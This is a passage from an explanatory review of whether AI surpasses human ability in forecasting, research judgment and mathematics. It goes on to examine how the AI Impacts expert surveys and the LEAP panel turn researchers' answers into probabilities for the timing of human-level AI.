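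In a different Metaculus contest, a bot was in first place on August 20, 2026, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws an earlier judgment that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, citing these standings. De Neufville discloses working with an AI forecasting company. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a more skeptical review of 11 analyses, does not accept that any bot has conclusively matched superforecasters. In one analysis, a language model beat a human crowd only after the researchers statistically corrected the model's probabilities but not the crowd's.

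The best AI systems have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which would be wrong only if AI became clearly better than human forecasters.

Some evidence suggests that human and AI forecasters have reached a common limit. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of them improved on that price. Among forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. None did reliably better, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

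The best AI system and the best human forecasters both ended up level with the market, as we would expect if the remaining error were irreducible. We would also expect this if forecasters who see a good price mostly stay close to it. If AI systems outperform both the market price and the professionals over the next year or two, this level was not an upper limit. Other kinds of question remain open. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI equal or superior to top humans on traditional questions but asks how well this success will carry over to others, such as conditional forecasts.

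### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for some work there is no good way to produce one. A computer can score a finished game of Go immediately. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was worth funding, and even then nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have achieved. Developers can train a model on experts' judgments instead, but then the model learns to agree with the experts, including when they are wrong.

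The chess experiment suggests a partial reply. If experts make different mistakes, a model trained on the judgments of many could average out those mistakes and become a better judge than any one expert. Developers can also train on real outcomes, although that data will arrive slowly.

AI has not yet reached the human level at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked language models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored close to chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

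With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way. The best model may have been barely better than guessing, but it was almost certainly worse than the human estimate. The test can't show whether a model has better judgment than the experts, because it counts every disagreement with them as a mistake, even when the experts are wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly gets around this problem. The researchers gave AI agents a research area's literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers people published in that area in 2026. A proposal that matched no human paper might have been a good idea that everyone had missed, so experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the unmatched proposals lowest. The agents were fairly good at finding directions that people went on to pursue,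 but much weaker at turning them into concrete approaches.

These reviewers were people judging how likely an idea was to succeed, and they might have underrated a truly original one. But if AI were already proposing better research than people do, experts would probably recognize at least some of it. The two studies show that AI has progressed less at proposing research than at work a computer can check, but they don't show that it can't improve.

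### Speed, copies and the limits of the brain

The brain's physical constraints are another reason to doubt that human ability is a general limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal, and has a few decades to learn a profession. A large data center uses more than a million times as much power and can hold more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Evolution produced brains that were good enough under tight constraints, so it would be a strange coincidence if humans had reached the best possible performance on every task.

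Even a machine that thinks no better than a person may produce better work if it is faster, as the persuasion experiments showed. A company can also run thousands of copies of a trained model, whereas each mathematician takes many years to train. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. The total is roughly 1,100 hours, or 28 working weeks for one person, but this excludes time spent on problems the model failed to solve.

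More copies don't always help. In the Metaculus contest, according to Wilson, the ten best bots together came within 0.26 points of the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12.08 points. These were different bots, not copies of one, but the weaker forecasts evidently worsened the average. Speed and numbers also can't remove irreducible error. A million copies of a perfect forecaster would still have an expected score of 0.09 on the event with a 90% chance.

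The physical argument therefore gives a good reason to expect that most tasks can be done better than humans do them. It doesn't show how much better a particular task can be done, or how soon AI will do it better.

### How long AI took to pass people at games

Some writers on AI used to expect it to pass through the whole range of human ability almost at once. The difference between an average person's brain and a genius's is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse's brain and a human's, so they reasoned that AI would take a long time to reach the level of the least able human and then quickly overtake the most able.

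According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs could play at the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, but took about 49 more years to surpass the best humans. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, the human range runs from about 800 to 2882.

Other games took less time, but still decades. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for programs to go from beginner to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level in that video game.

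These histories are evidence against both a sudden leap past human ability and a stop at human level. Chess programs kept improving for at least 11 years after surpassing the champions, and Go programs for at least three. Both figures run only to 2020, when AI Impacts compiled them. Nothing in the rules of either game limits programs to the level of the best human player.

Humans had not reached their own limit either. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes how human Go players became more creative after the release of Leela Zero, a free program whose reasoning they could study. AI Impacts thinks the highest human chess rating would probably have been lower if players had not been able to learn from programs. A milestone that requires AI to beat "the best humans" may therefore get harder as AI improves, unless the definition fixes the human standard at a certain year, as the expert panel's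 definition of AGI does. But learning from AI doesn't always help people much. In the persuasion experiments, AI coaching improved the debaters' results by only one point, which could easily have been luck.

### Mathematics in 2026

Games may be a special case, because they have fixed rules and a computer can play millions of them against itself. Mathematical research was a harder test. It is real intellectual work that people had pursued for centuries, and many of its open problems had defeated the best mathematicians.

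AI went through the human range in mathematics much faster than in chess. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls the news in mid-2025 that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. About 16 months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude models. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

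*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed that all the steps were valid. The AI did not work unaided, since Alpöge took part, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

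A single proof could be a fluke, so the totals are more informative. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Leech and colleagues report that in the October release, OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems and obtained results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

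Only 21% of the results in the release were counterexamples. If most had been, AI's results would be less impressive, since a fast machine can search for a single case that breaks a rule. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of human results over the previous decade.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof has to give people insight, and that these proofs do not. No human has read all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". For a forecaster, the objection concerns how to define the task. AI has gone beyond what people had managed in establishing which statements are true, but the Riemann proof has not yet explained why the theorem is true.

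An explanation of an AI's result can come after the result itself. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

Most of this success was on problems that people had already posed. The AI Impacts milestone also requires coming up with theorems worth proving, which is closer to the judgment that *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* are meant to measure.

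### Choosing a standard beyond human level

Human ability was not an upper limit for AI in chess, Go or solving open mathematical problems. AI passes human level in such fields, so forecasting later progress requires a standard that doesn't refer to people, such as an Elo rating or the share of a fixed list of problems solved. Where people may already be close to the limit, as in forecasting elections, reaching a milestone is more likely to depend on whether its definition requires AI to outperform people or only match them.

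Machines that only equal human performance would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, but not Grace and colleagues', which requires them to do better. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that some task on the list has a limit that people have already reached. The forecaster's cumulative probability of HLMI can then never exceed 90% under Grace and colleagues' definition, however distant the date, while Müller and Bostrom's imposes no such cap. Survey respondents probably don't read "better" so literally. Many would count equal work done faster and more cheaply as better, though the wording leaves unclear whether they should.

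A definition also needs to state the conditions of the comparison. In text conversations, AI beats elite debaters when there are no limits on how much or how fast it writes, but only ties with them under such limits. The comparison without limits is more relevant for most practical purposes, because people who use AI to persuade others won't restrict it for the sake of fairness. Under either condition, it is still undecided how AI compares with humans at persuading people face to face, persuading them against their own interests, or judging research.

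Which tools people may use matters just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. If a definition lets people use the same AI, they can always match its answer by copying it, and the AI will do better only where people slow it down or overrule it when it is right. A forecaster could then believe that AI will surpass every unaided mathematician and still think it unlikely to surpass mathematicians who use it.

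## How do surveys turn experts' opinions into probabilities?

The best-known probability estimates for HLMI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that AI Impacts and its collaborators began in 2016. The most quoted result of the 2023 survey is the year 2047, which the questionnaire never mentioned. AI Impacts asked about other years and other probabilities, and calculated the date from answers that varied widely.

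### Whom AI Impacts asks

Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers. This included everyone it could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

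Outsiders can check who qualifies under this rule, which they can't do when organizers choose experts by their own judgment. But the rule selects people who do AI research, and many have spent little time thinking about AI's long-term future. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

AI Impacts described the topic in its survey invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to accept or decline. It also announced the survey in advance, paid respondents about $50 and sent many reminders. About 15% of the people it contacted answered at least one question.

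The survey has too many questions for most people to answer in the 15 minutes it takes, so each respondent receives a random selection. In 2023, each person forecast four of the 39 narrow tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. For human-level AI in general, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Because AI Impacts assigns questions at random, a large difference between the answers to two versions of a question must come from the wording rather than from who answered.

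### Two ways of asking for a date

Half of the respondents received fixed-years questions, which for HLMI meant estimating the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half received fixed-probabilities questions, which meant estimating how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person received the same type throughout the survey. Both types produce three points on a cumulative probability curve, so a group with settled views should give much the same curve either way.

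In practice, fixed-years questions produce much later dates than fixed-probabilities questions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw answers from 2023. The median answers gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years when people were asked fixed-probabilities questions, but 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 when they were asked fixed-years questions.

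The difference is just as large after AI Impacts combines the answers. Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away for the fixed-years group, or roughly 2040 and 2057. They do not know which is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which gives a combined estimate of 2047.

The same thing happens with single occupations. When respondents were asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When respondents were asked for the year in which that probability would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

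One possible cause is that a question about when the probability will reach 90% assumes that it will. Someone who doubts this must still enter a number of years, whereas someone with a fixed-years question can enter 0%. The choice of years may also influence answers, since a respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might assume that the survey's designers consider these reasonable dates and spread their probabilities across them.

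### Fitting a curve to three answers

AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers to get their probability for every year. It needs these yearly probabilities to average the answers of people who were asked different questions. For example, one person may have given a probability for 2043, while another gave the year when the probability reaches 50%.

The curve is a gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and the probability that the milestone arrives around *t* years from now is proportional to

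*t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*).

A larger *k* means that the probability stays close to zero for longer before it starts to climb, and a larger *θ* stretches the whole curve over more years. If *F*(*t*) is the cumulative probability after *t* years, a computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that make

(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

as small as possible, where each *p* is a probability from the respondent's answers and each *t* is the matching number of years.

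A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable, but that more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. This gap adds little to the squared error because the two probabilities are only ten percentage points apart, but the curve's odds were 777 times the respondent's.

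These distortions make little difference to the combined forecast. When Adamczewski repeated the analysis with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the forecast hardly changed. Other standard curves gave similar results.

A gamma curve cannot express the view that a milestone may never arrive, because it eventually approaches 100% whatever the values of *k* and *θ*. A respondent who gives HLMI a 40% chance of ever happening is therefore assigned a curve that reaches 90% at some very distant date. This has little effect on the 10% point, but it makes the upper end of the combined curve hard to interpret.

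### Averaging the curves

AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, and it can be far from the date a typical respondent would give.

Three invented respondents give answers that follow the simplest gamma curve, with *k* = 1. If a respondent's median is *m* years away, their probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). The years in the table are rounded.

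| Respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Probability within 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 17 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 50 | 166 | 25% |

The three probabilities in the last column average 50%, so an analyst who averages the experts' curves would report a median of 21 years from now. The experts' individual medians are 5, 40 and 50 years, so an analyst who takes the middle one would report 40 years from the same nine answers.

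Respondent A causes the difference. By year 21, A is almost certain that the milestone has arrived, which raises the average even though B and C both consider it unlikely. An outlier can also make the date later. If a skeptic whose median is 500 years away replaces A, the average curve reaches 50% after about 78 years, while the middle median is 50 years.

The average and the median are both defensible. The average is the right probability for someone who thinks one respondent's curve is correct but has no idea whose. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it doesn't change if the most extreme respondents become more extreme.

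In the 2023 data, choosing the mean or the median of experts' probabilities has little effect on the 50% year for either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL) taken separately, but it has much more effect on the ends of the curve. Adamczewski found that the mean is always higher than the median in the early years, because a minority expects the milestone soon, and lower in the later years, because another minority expects it to take a very long time. Using the median therefore produces a more confident forecast, with most of the probability concentrated in fewer decades.

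Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 1,310, although the median was 20. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean was about 784,000 years. A few people had entered enormous numbers, and early answers couldn't offset them because nobody can give a date before the present.

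Some statisticians recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, because differences between small probabilities barely affect an ordinary average. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. But this method fails if anybody answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did, since a single 0% makes the group's estimate zero. Adamczewski could use it only by overriding the extreme answers, and the result then depended heavily on the threshold for overriding them.

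### What the surveys found

The series gives these combined medians, as Grace and colleagues report them:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about four months after the 2022 survey closed in August. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because among respondents given the fixed-probabilities questions, a difference this large would appear in about one in 10,000 surveys if opinion had stayed the same. The larger list of conferences does not explain the shift either, because authors from the new venues gave similar answers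 to those from NeurIPS and ICML.

The framing effect is also too small to explain the shift. Even the fixed-years group of 2023, which gave the later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, while the combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years. So the surveys are better evidence of a shift in researchers' expectations toward earlier dates than of any particular date.

Forecasts for narrow tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 were forecast earlier than before and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Many of these tasks were already expected soon, so their forecasts could not shift as far.

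The FAOL date varies more than the HLMI date, probably in part because its curve rises more slowly. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the HLMI curve rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. The FAOL curve rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a point a year, and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. If respondents gave a probability five points higher for every year, the HLMI median would move two or three years earlier and the FAOL median ten or more.

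Since mostly different people answer each round, the series can't show whether individuals change their minds. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had taken part in 2016. The group's combined HLMI median had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. At most, this suggests that researchers' forecasts were not getting steadily earlier before 2022.

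### Why are jobs so much later than tasks?

Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. But in all three surveys, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than 60 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so the gap isn't an accident of one sample.

Grace and colleagues list several differences between the questions that might explain the gap. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. For the assumption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent automation, because 0.4 × 50% = 20%. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about the next few decades.

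The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for the job they had named as among the last to be automated. They could hardly then give an earlier date for all jobs than for that one. People who answered the HLMI question weren't first reminded of the work that is hardest to automate.

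The jobs the AI researchers named fit this explanation, since they most often chose jobs like their own. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI Impacts could test the effect of the question sequence by giving half of the FAOL group the final question on its own.

Respondents may also have understood the wording differently. Grace and colleagues tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and got the impression that "occupations" might bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does. Despite the instruction, some respondents may also have estimated when workers would be replaced, not when replacing them would become feasible. If so, the 2047 date for tasks is partly a forecast for mental work, and the 2116 date for occupations is partly a forecast of how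 long society will take to adopt the machines.

Another result makes the FAOL date hard to use. Adamczewski plotted individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100 and found two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The combined 50% early in the next century therefore comes largely from averaging people who are almost sure that full automation will have happened with people who are almost sure it won't have. It doesn't show that a typical researcher thinks the probability is 50%. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they don't form two clusters.

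A third estimate from the survey uses neither question. The survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If someone has worked in an area for 5 years and thinks it covered 20% of the distance in that time, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL.

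This somewhat supports the earlier date, but less than it seems to. Each answer covers one area, such as vision or translation, and HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level. On the other hand, 60% of researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and the calculation doesn't include that acceleration.

### One headline or two?

Readers who see two dates can quote the one they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

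Adamczewski therefore recommends treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight, as AI Impacts already pools fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

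(The 50% date for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116 because Adamczewski recalculated it.) The new headline 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known one, although the survey answers are the same. Most of that shift must come from pooling, since the other changes have little effect on the 50% date. The pooled curve reaches 80% even before the HLMI curve does because of median averaging.

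Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in the choice of the median. Pooling makes the most sense if both groups were thinking of the same event. If one group was thinking about mental tasks and the other about replacing every plumber and surgeon, the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either event, and readers are better off with two dates and an explanation of why they differ.

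Adamczewski is much more confident about another recommendation, to show how far respondents disagree. The published charts surround the combined curve with a narrow 95% confidence band, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion and shrinks as more people take part. A casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart. In the pooled analysis, even the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103.

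Researchers don't seem to realize how much they disagree. Of the 671 survey respondents asked how much their view on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If they would have given HLMI an average probability of 30% by 2047, rather than the respondents' 50%, the average for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%. Treating 50% as the view of the whole group therefore assumes that nonrespondents think much like respondents.

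A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted that its respondents were representative. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about the technology's risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would probably have answered differently from those who responded.

AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers, which used similar recruitment, had a 4% response rate. This is a fair defense of the team's effort, but a sample can be biased even if the response rate is normal.

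The checks on who took part are more useful. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw questions about human extinction. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most skipped question, at 10%, was about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. In 2022, Grace also tried invitations with different logos, including those of organizations known for their concern about AI risk, and the response rate before reminders stayed between 8% and 9%.

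AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that safety advocates did not produce the survey's well-known figure for risk. It is weaker evidence that the predicted dates are unbiased, because excitement about AI could lead researchers who expect it soon to answer the survey, even if they have no interest in safety.

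The comparison of demographic groups is more relevant to dates. The team looked up details of non-respondents and found that people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part. Respondents from this group expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others did, so a sample with the right share of them would have given a slightly earlier date. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate can't have changed the result much. Neither check can detect a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents of the same background.

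### How much are the answers worth?

AI researchers' lack of training in forecasting hasn't obviously made their recent predictions worse than other forecasters'. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, but superforecasters had been further off.

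Inconsistency is the more serious problem, and AI Impacts puts it first among the survey's weaknesses. It writes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and differ so much that individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average. It responds mainly by asking the same question in several ways, reporting the differences and keeping the wording constant from year to year.

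A larger sample wouldn't help, because averaging can't remove an error when the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The 17-year difference between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions would remain if 20,000 people answered instead of 2,778. Averaging the results from the two versions is a sensible compromise, but the true date could be earlier or later than both.

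People may also be unused to expressing small probabilities. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment on extinction risk by Karger and colleagues, in which some participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities were almost a million times lower than those of other participants. AI Impacts doubts that this effect explains its own results on risk, because someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. The same reasoning suggests that the problem is minor for the 50% date, though it could affect the earliest part of the curve.

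AI Impacts argues that governments must act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. This is a reasonable case for running the survey, but AI Impacts does not claim that the forecasts are highly reliable. Respondents give their dates within about fifteen minutes, without seeing anyone else's reasoning, and their payment doesn't depend on whether they are right.

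## What do standing panels and forecasting platforms add?

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel put in more effort than respondents to AI Impacts' surveys. They answer new questions every month, explain their answers in writing and compete for prizes for accuracy. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. The median date for AGI is 2050 among LEAP's experts and 2030 on Metaculus.

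### Who sits on LEAP

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the panel had 339 experts over its first three waves in 2025. They included 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The panel's organizers looked for experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies, whereas AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published at certain conferences.

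Experts earn $2,000 for a year of surveys, each with five or six questions, and can win more for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. These are still short times for a question as hard as when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project doesn't rely on experts for such dates, because experts are far from a consensus and most don't seem to have thought much about AGI.

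As with any survey, the people who agreed to take part differ from those who declined. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI safety, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered the first wave. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues give less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones, which hardly changes the results. Weighting can't correct for differences within a group, for example if the lab employees who joined expect faster progress than those who declined.

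### What monthly waves and written reasons show

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can show whether individuals have changed their minds. Panelists rated how much AI will affect society by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. New members can't have caused this shift, but it was small, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

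LEAP also allows comparisons between groups. In the spring of 2026, it asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Forecasts varied much less by type of expertise. In the first three waves, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on most questions.

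Panelists often give a range as well as a central estimate, so Murphy and colleagues could separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. They used a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within forecasts + variance between central forecasts.

Suppose one expert expects a value of 10 and another expects 30, each with a standard deviation of 5. The variance within forecasts is 25 and the variance between them is 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total. In LEAP's data, 49% of the variance came from the experts' own uncertainty, so about half would remain even if they all settled on the same central estimate.

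Panelists' written reasons help explain why their forecasts differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had recently held back its Mythos model voluntarily. Panelists who expected a restriction soon took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected one later argued that companies' restraint makes government action less necessary. The disagreement was partly about how governments behave, which a median year would not reveal.

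Summaries can lose this detail. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the institute's blog post on an earlier wave left out nuance that was in the full report.

### What "median 2050" means

LEAP asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means roughly a system on sale that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work. LEAP also asked in what year they expect this agreement, assuming it happens. The median expert's probability was 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

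The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if the panel agrees at some point before 2100. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that the panel does agree gives an overall probability of 40%.

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

On these figures, the panel more likely than not won't have agreed by 2050 that AGI exists. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057.

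These products are approximate because each 80% and 50% is the median of a different set of answers. An example with three invented panelists shows how the products can be wrong.

| Panelist | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if so | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panelist's overall probability is only 25%. The two differ because B has the middle answer in one column and C has it in the other. If the people most confident that AGI will arrive also expected it soonest, the same person would have both middle answers, and multiplying the medians would give the right result. That pattern seems likely, so 40% is probably not far off for the real panel, but checking would require the individual answers.

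### Letting the panel decide

For many of LEAP's questions, such as how much electricity AI will use, the institute can look up the answer later. It can't do this for AGI, because two experts could examine the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. Instead, the institute can score the AGI forecasts against a vote by the panel.

The drawback is that panelists are then forecasting a vote. A panelist might give AGI itself an 85% chance, and give the panel a 90% chance of recognizing AGI if it arrives and a 20% chance of wrongly declaring it if it doesn't. That panelist should answer LEAP's question with 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2, or about 80%. The panel might also take years to agree that a system is AGI, in which case the median year for the vote would be later than the median year for AGI.

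The institute itself mistook a forecast of panelists' votes for the probability of an outcome in its first major report on LEAP, published in November 2025. LEAP had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

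These are different quantities, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with an example. A forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and if it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is therefore

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

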